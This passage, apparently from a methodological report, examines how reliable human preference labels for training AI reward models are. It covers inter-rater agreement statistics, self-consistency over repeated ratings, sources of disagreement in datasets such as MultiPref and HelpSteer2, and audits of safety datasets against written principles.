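This kind of filtering can create agreement where there was none. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three must get the same result, so keeping the three closest labels gives 100% agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker on a graded scale, but it still raises kappa. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on student writing, explaining that agreement on filtered data describes only the cases where people already showed some consensus and leaves out the most difficult ones.

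Besides filtering, HelpSteer2's figures differ because 0.465 describes agreement on scores for single responses, while 0.389 describes agreement on the difference between two scores. Raters might agree that both answers to an easy question are good and still disagree about which is better. A reward model trained on comparisons depends on agreement about which answer is better.

Kappa also falls when nearly all answers deserve the same score. Even after filtering, HelpSteer2's weighted kappa for coherence was only 0.428, because almost every response was coherent and the average score was 3.6 out of 4. This kappa was much lower than the one for helpfulness, but a rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that two raters typically differed slightly less on coherence (about 0.7 points) than on helpfulness (about 0.8).

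HealthBench has the same kind of imbalance, since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. They were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, which is roughly the rate at which two physicians agreed, because nearly all cases had two. With chance agreement of about 65%, kappa would be only about 0.36.

According to the same reanalysis, agreement between physicians in HealthBench ranged from 55% to 75%, which seems inconsistent with 77.5% overall. The range probably refers to macro-F1, which measures how well raters match on "met" and on "not met" separately, then averages the two. *ClinConsensus* follows HealthBench in using macro-F1 because it is less sensitive to unequal numbers of labels than raw agreement is. With HealthBench's proportions of "met" and "not met" labels, 77.5% agreement corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 68%, which is within the published range.

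Combining several criteria can also raise measured agreement. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, higher than the average for the separate criteria. If every rater gives high marks for clarity and low marks for depth, pooling the marks counts this as agreement, even if the raters can't agree on which answers are clearer.

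Comparisons within one project are more informative. In *Safe RLHF*, raters agreed more often with each other and with the researchers when they judged helpfulness and safety separately than when they judged which response was better overall. They may have agreed less on the overall judgment because they weighted the two qualities differently, or because the overall question was vague.

Even with the same raters and instructions, agreement depends on how similar the answers are. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) points out that pairs of similar outputs often have no clear correct choice. Agreement may therefore fall as assistants improve, because raters are choosing between two good answers.

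### Agreement without criteria

Suppose two raters ignore the instructions and each independently picks the longer answer 90% of the time. Both pick the longer answer for 81% of pairs and both pick the shorter one for 1%, so they agree 82% of the time. This is higher than any percentage in the table, even though neither rater has applied a criterion.

Kappa may not reveal the problem. If the longer answer appears on each side equally often, both raters choose A half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. But if the same choices are recorded as "longer" and "shorter" instead of A and B, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0. A team can run this check on its existing labels. If kappa stays well above 0, the raters share something besides a preference for length, though it could be another habit, such as favoring bullet points.

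Nvidia tried a different check by asking raters to explain their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted the factors mentioned in these explanations. It found factors close to the project's criteria in 90.1% of explanations and purely stylistic factors in 5.9%. The researchers took this as evidence that raters had followed the guidance to focus on substance.

This is better evidence than agreement alone because it concerns raters' reasons for their choices. But raters who have been told to focus on substance know which reasons the company wants to read. A rater who likes long answers can call the longer one "more complete", and the language model would classify that as a reason about correctness or completeness.

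Careful experts often disagree about hard cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% agreement overall but only 48% on a borderline type of abnormality. HealthBench's physicians also disagreed mostly about borderline answers. This is partly because the analysis used the same votes to measure quality and disagreement, but a weaker effect remained when the researchers left out the case in question.

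The headache pair could divide experts in the same way if we removed Answer A's false promise. Two doctors might then agree on every medical fact but disagree about whether a frightened person is more likely to book an appointment after five kind paragraphs or three blunt sentences. A team that discarded the pair because the doctors disagreed would lose a case its criteria need to address.

### Checking raters against gold labels

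Designers or experts can set gold labels for some pairs in advance, marking which response is better. A team can then mix these pairs with the ordinary ones and measure how often each rater agrees with the labels. This would expose raters who always choose the longer response, as long as the shorter one is the correct choice in enough of the test pairs.

High agreement with gold labels guarantees high agreement among raters. If two raters each match the gold label on 95% of pairs, they can disagree with each other on at most 10%. The reverse doesn't hold, because raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

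At lower levels, the two measures can differ considerably. If two raters each match the gold label 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they are both right on 56% of pairs and both wrong on 6%, so they agree on about 62%. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed more often than this, at 72.6%. We can't determine why from the agreement rate alone. They may have matched the researchers much more often than the cutoff required, since a rate of about 84% with independent mistakes would produce this result, or they may have shared habits that the researchers didn't have.

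When raters agree with each other but not with the gold label, the label may be wrong. Suppose the gold label allows someone with new morning headaches to wait a month for an examination, and ten nurses all reject it. The nurses have made an error if their job is to apply company policy, but if the company hired them for their medical knowledge, it should probably change the label.

Designers also disagree among themselves. Ouyang and colleagues cite a 2020 summarization project in which researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If OpenAI's researchers were no more consistent than that, a candidate who reached 75% agreement with one of them would have agreed with that person more often than a colleague did. A team can have several designers label each test pair and use only the pairs they agree on, but the test then consists mostly of easy cases, and a rater can pass it without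 showing how she handles hard ones.

Labels can still be useful for training when individual raters often disagree with researchers. Bai and colleagues found that the reward model they had trained on crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because the model learned what many raters had in common but not all of their individual quirks. The comparison used only about 320 examples, though, and the researchers suspected that these were unrepresentative.

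Testing a model on the people who trained it has a similar problem to relying on their agreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this "perilous" because a good result shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those people. OpenAI partly addressed this for InstructGPT by dividing its raters into five groups, training reward models on four groups and testing them on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from, so they had learned more than the quirks of particular raters. But all the groups came from the same pool of screened raters, so the result doesn't show whether people who failed the screen would have chosen similarly.

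### When low agreement is the correct result

When a company asks users about their own tastes, agreement can be close to chance. Suppose 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other in every pair of answers. Two users picked at random will agree 52% of the time, and if the popular answer is A as often as B, kappa will be 0.04. Yet with 1,000 users per pair, the company can estimate the 60% to within about three percentage points, and a second sample of users should give nearly the same result.

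Coyne therefore rules out agreement statistics as a test of such ratings. Likewise, the low kappa of the raters who reported their own feelings about hate speech doesn't mean they did their job badly. If the company dropped users who often disagreed with the majority, kappa would rise, but the estimate of what users want would become less accurate.

Raters can apply written criteria correctly and still have low agreement. If two answers are equally good under the criteria and the screen doesn't offer a tie, raters have to choose arbitrarily and will agree about half the time. Raters may also disagree because the criteria don't rank accuracy against comfort, and more training in the same criteria won't remove that disagreement.

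A company with only three or five labels per pair can't easily distinguish these cases from carelessness. Adding more raters would show whether the choices differ from chance. The company would have to ask the same people again to find out whether each person holds a stable view.

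## Finding out why raters disagree with each other and with themselves

Suppose we ask ten raters which headache answer is more helpful, and six choose A. Some of the six may like being comforted. Some may take "helpful" to mean "supportive". Others may accept the company's definition but give kindness more weight than safety when the two conflict. A few may have missed the last line of Answer A, which promises the woman that nothing is wrong. Some may have had no opinion and clicked A because the screen required a choice.

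Raters may disagree because a definition was unclear, because someone skipped a line, or because someone had no opinion, and each problem needs a different fix. The disagreement looks the same in the ratings whatever the reason, so the company has to go back to the raters to find out why they disagreed.

### Asking the same raters again

The company can sample contested pairs and ask their raters follow-up questions. It should start with questions that reveal whether a rater was careless or had no opinion.

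| What the company does | What the rater does | Likely explanation | What to do with her label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the pair after several days, along with some easy pairs | Gets the easy pairs wrong | Careless error | Discard it |
| Same | Gets the easy pairs right but changes her choice on this one | No settled opinion | Record no preference |
| Gives her the relevant medical facts and asks again | Changes her choice | Error through missing knowledge | Correct it |
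| Asks her to mark accuracy, urgency and comfort separately | Gives the same marks as raters who chose the other answer | Conflict between criteria | Rank the criteria, then ask again |
| Gives her a written definition of "helpful" | Changes her choice | A different reading of the criterion | Correct it, and add the definition to the instructions |
| Asks which answer she would rather receive | Names the answer she has kept choosing | Taste | Keep it only if the company wants to measure taste |

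If the company gave raters the medical facts first, a rater with no opinion might switch choices by chance and appear to be correcting an error. The two answers should also swap positions when raters see the pair again, because position alone can affect a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

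The last question in the table can also reveal a disagreement about policy. If a rater would rather receive B herself but still marks A as better for a frightened user, she is disagreeing with the company's definition rather than following her taste. Whether the company should overrule her depends on why it consulted her.

### What divides raters in two large datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using individual labels previously available only in combined form. In MultiPref, four raters from a pool of 189 judged each pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair but scored the two answers separately, so the researchers treated the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

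A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

The gap between 39% and 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's raters were more divided, because having more raters per pair makes a disagreement more likely. If every rater independently chose the more popular answer 80% of the time, raters would disagree on 48% of pairs with three raters and 59% with four.

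The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 more pairs from each dataset, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.59 and 0.58. They could assign several causes to one pair, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear request, which the answers interpret differently | 20% | 22% |
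| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns about the request | 16% | 0% |
| Whether the assistant is able to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |

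Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" and not from raters' mistakes. Their percentages support a weaker conclusion, because they coded the answers without questioning the raters. In one MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer has 356 words while the other has 53. Length is the most obvious explanation for the raters' disagreement, but the data can't show whether a given rater found the long answer tedious, thought that a helpful answer should cover all the options, or clicked at random.

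### Taste or an unfinished criterion

Some of the ten causes of disagreement are easier to classify than others. One user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky", and the two answers were different nonsense poems. If raters disagree about which is funnier, a guideline could settle that only by imposing its writer's taste.

When raters disagree over an unclear request, their instructions usually don't say how to handle it. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked the assistant to pretend to be a database server. One answer described itself as robust and scalable, and the other printed a command prompt. A rater can defend either reading of the request. A company could tell raters to favour the more literal reading, or to favour an answer that asks what the user meant. Raters could then apply that rule regardless of their personal taste.

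Refusals also depend on policy. A MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejected the idea, and the other listed some methods. Raters may have strong feelings about this, but a company that wants consistent behaviour has to decide what its assistant should do. The zeros for HelpSteer2 are probably due more to its prompts than to its raters, since MultiPref took some prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

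The right technical level for an answer depends on who is asking. One user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and wasn't sure what it meant. If the criterion is that answers should suit the user's knowledge, this detail favours the simpler explanation. A rater who chose the more technical one may have missed the detail or been thinking of a reader like herself.

Length and format are the most common causes of disagreement and the hardest to classify. MultiPref asked raters what they preferred, so a dislike of long answers is a legitimate reason for a choice. HelpSteer2 asked how helpful each answer was, so the same dislike is relevant only if length affects helpfulness. To test whether raters disagree because of taste or because they lack information about the user, a team could give half of them a sentence about her, such as that she is reading on her phone between meetings. If those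 raters disagree less, they had lacked information about the user. If they remain divided, taste becomes a more likely explanation.

### Reward models that take sides

If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, a reward model should somehow reflect that split. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, once on the majority choice for each pair and once on every individual label. They then tested whether a small gap between the scores of two answers indicated that raters had disagreed about them.

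Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divisive pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that raters agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two larger published reward models scored 0.40 and 0.49 on MultiPref. So a developer who used close scores to find contested pairs would do slightly worse than one who picked pairs at random. Training on every label instead of the majority choice didn't fix this.

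A single score for each answer also can't distinguish indifference from an even division, because the right gap is zero in both cases.

The researchers therefore trained a model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer's score. Two answers count as tied if their scores differ by less than 0.5, and a difference of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference. Suppose the difference averages zero. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If it is 2, the model predicts that about 20% will call it a tie and 45% will have a strong preference, with half of that 45% favoring each answer.

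This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and predicted individual choices as accurately as the ordinary models. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are improvements, but a model with a score of 0.62 still ranks the wrong pair as more divisive almost four times in ten. A team could use it to help decide which pairs to send to more raters, but its predictions don't show whether raters disagreed because of taste or because a criterion was unfinished.

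An AI grader named a winner about as often for MultiPref pairs on which people disagreed (73.8%) as for those on which they agreed (73.1%). When people disagreed about whether an answer that complied with a request was better than one that refused, the grader chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A company that replaced its raters with this grader would no longer see the disagreement, and would in effect be basing its policy on refusals on the grader's choices.

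### Raters who use "helpful" differently

Psychologists say a measure has measurement invariance when it works the same way for everyone. Ratings of "helpful" lack it when some raters take the word to mean informative, others supportive and others actionable, and the average of their scores then has no clear meaning. Suppose one rater of each kind scores Answer A, and they give it 2, 5 and 4 out of 5 respectively, for an average of 3.7. If the company hired three more people who read "helpful" as supportive and also gave 5, the average would rise to 4.3, even though neither the answer nor anyone's opinion of it had changed.

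Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, point out that differences in interpretation and differences in preference call for different responses. A developer might personalize the assistant if raters want different things, but should fix the question if they only read a word differently. Otherwise it might build a soothing assistant for someone who likes blunt answers but chose soothing ones because they thought "helpful" referred to tone.

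Interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgements may reveal the problem, but repeating the question won't. The company could ask them to define "helpful" before they see any answers, and then to think aloud as they compare a pair.

Raters who are asked afterwards to explain their choices may give a misleading account. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants raised no objection in 91% of these trials. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then was shown the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised that response for its "specific and accurate information".

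The experiment shows that raters can write a fluent explanation for a choice they never made. This weakens the evidence from written reasons, such as those Nvidia collected to check that its raters had followed the guidance. But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. People saw only one response on the explanation page, and some may have noticed the swap without objecting. A few justifications fitted the response they had really chosen.

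Differential item functioning is a statistical method for finding questions that otherwise similar people from different groups answer differently. Suppose a company employs raters in two countries. It records how often each rater picks the warmer answer as more helpful across many other pairs, then compares raters from the two countries who have similar records. If 70% of those in one country choose Answer A for the headache question and 40% in the other do, a general taste for warmth can't explain the difference. Raters in the two countries are responding differently to something about this pair, perhaps because they have different expectations of how doctors should speak.

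The method needs many pairs, and the company has to know which groups to compare. It would miss a difference between two neighbours in how they read "helpful". It can also miss a difference that affects every pair equally. If everyone in one country takes "helpful" to mean "supportive", they will choose warmer responses on the other pairs too, and the company will mistake this for a general liking for warmth.

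To catch that case, the company could ask separately which answer is more informative, which is more supportive and which gives clearer steps. If raters in the two countries agree on all three but disagree about which answer is more helpful, they either understand "helpful" differently or weigh the qualities differently. The interviews can then help to decide which.

### Differences between groups

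Research on offensive language gives some reason to expect such differences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites a study by Sap and colleagues in which raters' identities and beliefs influenced what they labelled as toxic. It also cites Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models fit the judgements of Western, white, college-educated and younger people disproportionately well.

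Group membership seems to be much less useful for predicting who will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, on a scale where 1 means as much variation as in a random selection of that person's ratings. Race, sex, age, education, income, politics and religion explained almost none of the differences between people. Women scored 0.04 higher than men, for example, a tiny difference that was not statistically significant. Results were much the same in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people and AI models.

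A company therefore can't improve consistency by recruiting from one group. But two equally consistent groups can hold opposite views, and a company that hires from only one of them will get stable labels that leave out the other group's views.

### When one person's scores conflict

In PRISM, one person said "Hello" to an assistant, which replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

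Ghafouri and colleagues regard these scores as non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion on the question. The term comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that on many policy questions, people's answers were almost uncorrelated with their own answers months later. They had apparently replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later survey researchers found that offering a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

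The researchers distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One PRISM rater scored the same reply 87 and then 54. The reply took no position on whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the rater may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Both judgements are reasonable, but a single rating would record only the one that came to mind that day.

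They also set aside measurement artifacts, where something went wrong with the task. In one case, an assistant repeated a user's question word for word instead of answering it, and the same rater scored the reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The 1 is plainly right, and the 47 suggests that the rater hadn't read the reply.

These categories are useful, but the greeting is a less clear example than it seems. The rater may have meant 100 as "nothing wrong with it", 10 as "this told me nothing" and 50 as "neither good nor bad". The problem would then be that the scale doesn't define a perfect greeting. A question about the assistant's role, such as whether the reply is acceptable, might have got the same answer all three times. The researchers recommend a choice between acceptable and unacceptable for content like this.

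### How often it happens

Ghafouri and colleagues searched the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for cases where one person had rated two similar prompts, or the answers to them, at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 19.9% of similar pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673). Neither percentage precisely measures how often people contradict themselves.

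In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the others, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better. The total is also uncertain, because 55% of pairs are reported as inconsistent in an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold on a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of those four, for example, one prompt asked for a description of children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for a more graphic version with injuries. Someone who rated the graphic version 20 points higher is included in the 35.7% as inconsistent, but the detailed analysis counts that response as correct. By that analysis, about 106 of the 240 cases were of this kind.

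The remaining three pairs make a better test, because one researcher judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. Ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. In the most extreme case, a person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. Someone else might judge equivalence differently, but it is hard to see how the difference in wording could justify these two ratings.

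The researchers classified 25 of 44 PRISM cases (57%) as non-attitudes, but they had chosen all 44 because the person's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. The 57% is a share of known inconsistencies, so it doesn't mean that most ratings lack an opinion behind them. The researchers say that their method can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

The classification was also partly circular. The researchers were likely to count a case as a non-attitude if they couldn't think of a reasonable preference someone might hold about it. They applied this test to greetings and thanks, and found that all 18 inconsistencies on such generic content were non-attitudes. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

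### Removing inconsistent raters

Inconsistency matters more if it changes the combined result. Ghafouri and colleagues drew small groups of raters from PluriHarms and report that leaving out the less consistent ones flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. They conclude that inconsistent ratings make the combined judgement too permissive.

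This conclusion is doubtful because the paper had no repeated ratings and instead measured inconsistency by how much a rater's scores varied within a theme. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about child safety between 95 and 100, while another gives 30 to a question about online safety lessons and 95 to a request for grooming tactics. The second rater looks less consistent, but she may be drawing finer distinctions and might give the same scores next month. Strict raters also have little room to vary near the top of the scale, which could produce some of the link between consistency and harm ratings.

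Many prompts have close majorities, so some verdicts would flip after almost any change to the group. In an appendix, verdicts flipped on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half of raters voted and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. Comparing these numbers with the flips from randomly chosen halves would show how many were due to consistency. A flipped verdict isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

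### Repeating choices after three days

Raters can also look less consistent when they score answers out of 100 than when they choose between two answers. A rater who gives one answer 87 one day and 54 the next may give another answer 60 and then 30, and so prefer the first answer both times.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, published in October 2026, participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories and said which they would prefer to receive. Only one of the answers drew on personal information they had supplied. Three days later, ten of the participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

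These people were the users, reporting their own taste, so they didn't have to guess what somebody else wanted or interpret a company's criteria. They still changed their choice about a third of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate of making the same choice again could easily be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and ten people may not be typical.

Even an exact figure of 68% could have two different explanations. People might have a fixed preference in 36% of pairs and toss a coin in the rest, or they might lean towards one answer in every pair and choose it 80% of the time. Leaving ties aside, both would produce the same choice twice in 68% of cases. Showing each pair a third time wouldn't distinguish them, since both predict the same choice all three times in 52% of cases. In the first case, the labels for most pairs contain no information about what people like, whereas in the second,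 every label contains some, and collecting more will reveal the preference.

Asking raters how strong their preferences are may help to separate these cases. People repeated 74% of the choices they had originally marked "much better" and 59% of those marked "slightly better", as we would expect if weak preferences are closer to guesses. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six if strength had no effect. The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their reward model.

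Raters may be more consistent when the question is closer to a matter of fact. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. They gave exactly the same score in 19 of 24 cases for similarity of meaning and 18 of 24 for similarity of form. This is a good result, because repeating an exact score is harder than choosing the same side twice, but 24 repeats are very few. A company could use its own data to check whether raters who apply written criteria to an assistant's answers are equally consistent.

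The timing of the repeat may matter as well. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress or distressing material may change what raters reward, although they have no data yet. If a whole team works under the same strain, its members' ratings could all change in the same way, and they could still agree with each other. A company could look for this by giving raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift.

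### Objections and the cost of checking

Some researchers would say that new categories are unnecessary because a statistical model can allow for unreliable raters and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available. But they argue that a response without an opinion contains no information about values, whereas a constructed preference contains some as long as the wording stays the same, and that treating both as noise hides this difference. This is a good reason to find out which kind of response a dataset contains, though a richer model may still be the best way to use the labels once a team knows.

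Collecting more labels averages out inconsistencies only when raters' shifts cancel out. In PluriHarms, 22% of people rated two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only one point because people shifted in opposite directions. For the two reactor prompts, 24% of people gave ratings that far apart, and the averages differed by 15 points. More raters would not have removed that gap, because the wording pushed many people's ratings in the same direction.

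Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of the evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and rate clear items consistently, and that these inconsistencies vary with wording and content. This rules out the explanation that the raters never pay attention. The argument is less convincing for greetings, because a careful rater might well stop concentrating when scoring "Hi there!" for the third time.

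A basic check of whether raters agree with themselves is inexpensive. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% adds 500 ratings and $250 to a budget of $5,000. Testing different wordings as well brings the extra cost to 15–25%, and a full study with interviews and comparisons between groups adds at least 50%.

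They consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one person's consistency. That many can identify someone who is guessing on easy items, but can't reliably rank ordinary raters. A person who would repeat 70% of her choices in the long run will often score between 60% and 80% on 20 repeats. A company with a small budget would learn more by pooling repeats across raters and comparing types of prompt, for instance to see whether people change their minds more about medical reassurance than about arithmetic.

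## Checking the labels against the stated criteria

A company can show raters the same pairs again or interview them only while it can still reach them. After that, an auditor has to check the labels by working out which answer in each pair a person applying the criteria would have chosen, then counting how often the raters chose it.

### Judging each pair under each principle

Buyl and colleagues have a language model judge each pair once for every principle on a list. For a given principle, the model names the answer that follows it better, or reports that neither does. The verdicts together put the pair into one of three classes:

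- Consensus: at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other.
- Conflict: at least two principles favour different answers.
- Indifference: no principle favours either answer.

Buyl and colleagues take the idea of discretion from law, where judges need it when principles conflict or do not settle a case. When the principles reach a consensus, raters have no discretion because the choice is already determined. They call a choice against the consensus arbitrary, and measure arbitrariness as the share of consensus pairs in which the rater made such a choice. In a conflict, any choice sides with some principles against others. The supremacy of accuracy over kindness, for instance, is the share of conflicts between the two in which the rater chose the more accurate answer.

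In this invented example, a company audits 200 pairs of answers to health questions against three principles: make no claims that the user's message cannot support, say when someone needs a doctor, and respond kindly.

| Class | Pairs | What the raters chose |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 90 | The favoured answer in 72 pairs, the other in 18 |
| Conflict | 60 | In the 40 pairs where accuracy and kindness conflict, the kinder answer in 28 |
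| Indifference | 50 | Either answer, since the principles predict nothing |

Arbitrariness is 18 out of 90, or 20%. The supremacy of kindness over accuracy is 28 out of 40, or 70%.

The headache pair belongs in the second row, because accuracy and referral favour Answer B while kindness favours Answer A. By this definition Ana's choice of A is not arbitrary, even though she just picked the answer she liked. Her taste could still show up in the supremacies. If the company's instructions put accuracy before kindness and raters chose the kinder answer in 70% of conflicts between the two, they were not applying the instructions. They might have been following their taste, as Ana does, or their own idea of what an assistant is for, as Ben does.

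Buyl and colleagues combine the supremacies into one priority weight for each principle, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. The difference between two weights predicts how often one principle beats the other, using the same function as the Bradley–Terry formula. If kindness wins 70% of its conflicts with accuracy, its weight should be about 0.85 higher than accuracy's.

### Results for two safety datasets

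The audit covered 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness, safety and overall labels. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the pairs using 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew an assistant's principles from public input. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs.

| Labels | Choices against a consensus |
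|---|---|
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 28.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, overall | 14.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness | 20.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, safety | 14.0% |

The labels follow the consensus more often than the half expected by chance. Buyl and colleagues still consider the rates of disagreement high, and conclude that raters often use their discretion arbitrarily.

"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because neither dataset came with this list of principles. Anthropic asked its raters which response was more harmful. PKU-SafeRLHF's helpfulness labels concern quality, clarity and relevance, so a rater who chose a clear but dangerous answer may have followed her instructions and still gone against a consensus about safety. This may be why the helpfulness labels go against the consensus more often than the safety labels do.

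A pair also counts as a consensus when 20 principles are indifferent and only one, against having a human-like identity, slightly favours one answer. A rater who chose the other answer because it was better written would raise the arbitrariness rate. An auditor could check how much this matters by recalculating the rate using only pairs in which several principles agree.

When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, the raters' choices fit the question they were asked. They sided most strongly with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least with those favoring helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though they didn't side with any principle every time. We would expect this order from people applying a criterion of harmlessness, but the raters' own tastes could have produced much the same order, since most people also dislike racist or cruel answers.

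In PKU-SafeRLHF, the overall labels put 25.6% of pairs of principles in a different order from the helpfulness labels, and 32.1% in a different order from the safety labels. This suggests that the overall labels reflect helpfulness more than safety, but each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

### When the judging model is wrong

All these results depend on how GPT-4o interprets the principles. Its overall choices went against the consensus in fewer than 1% of pairs. Buyl and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o having supplied the consensus. On Anthropic's data, two models that hadn't supplied it disagreed with it more often, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. Some of the raters' 28.9% disagreement with the consensus may likewise come from differences in how they and GPT-4o understand the principles.

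We can estimate how much the judge's errors would matter. Suppose GPT-4o names the wrong answer in a share j of consensus pairs, raters choose the wrong answer in a share e, and the two kinds of error are independent. The auditor records an arbitrary choice whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

measured arbitrariness = e(1 − j) + j(1 − e)

If the measured rate is 28.9%, raters were actually wrong in about 24% of pairs if j is 10%, and about 15% if j is 20%.

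Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair in both orders and excluded the few cases in which the order affected its verdict. They also cite research in which models performed as well as human annotators. But a model can misread a principle in the same way in both orders. Under one of the 21 principles, the assistant should never provide information unless it is very confident that the information is valid. The paper shortens this to "Be confident in responses". A judge that worked from the short name might favour answers that merely sound confident, which is nearly the opposite of what the principle requires. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a single principle, such as "reject cruelty", can require discretion.

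People could check the judge model by taking a random sample of consensus pairs and deciding which answer follows each principle better, without seeing the model's verdict or the original label. If they disagreed with the model in 20 of 200 pairs, its error rate would probably be between 6% and 14%, and the auditor could correct the arbitrariness rate for that error. At least two people should judge each pair to show how often the checkers disagree with each other, because the comparison is only useful if they rarely do.

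As a separate check on whether the list of principles is complete, people could read the pairs in which raters went against the consensus and look for a good reason to make the same choice. For example, none of the 21 principles mentions clarity or repetition, although "be helpful" could cover both. If the rejected answers were often repetitive, the auditor should add a principle about repetition and run the audit again. Buyl and colleagues warn that adding principles reduces indifference but will probably create more conflicts, which means more pairs in which no choice counts as a mistake.

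### Predicting choices from features of the answers

An auditor can look for features that chosen answers have and rejected answers lack, instead of relying on a list of principles. Two studies from 2023 made this approach influential, and newer work has qualified both.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria they feel are important". Another group marked whether each answer contained any of ten errors, such as false statements, repetition or an unjustified refusal. The researchers then calculated how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, much more than factual errors or changes to information the user had supplied.

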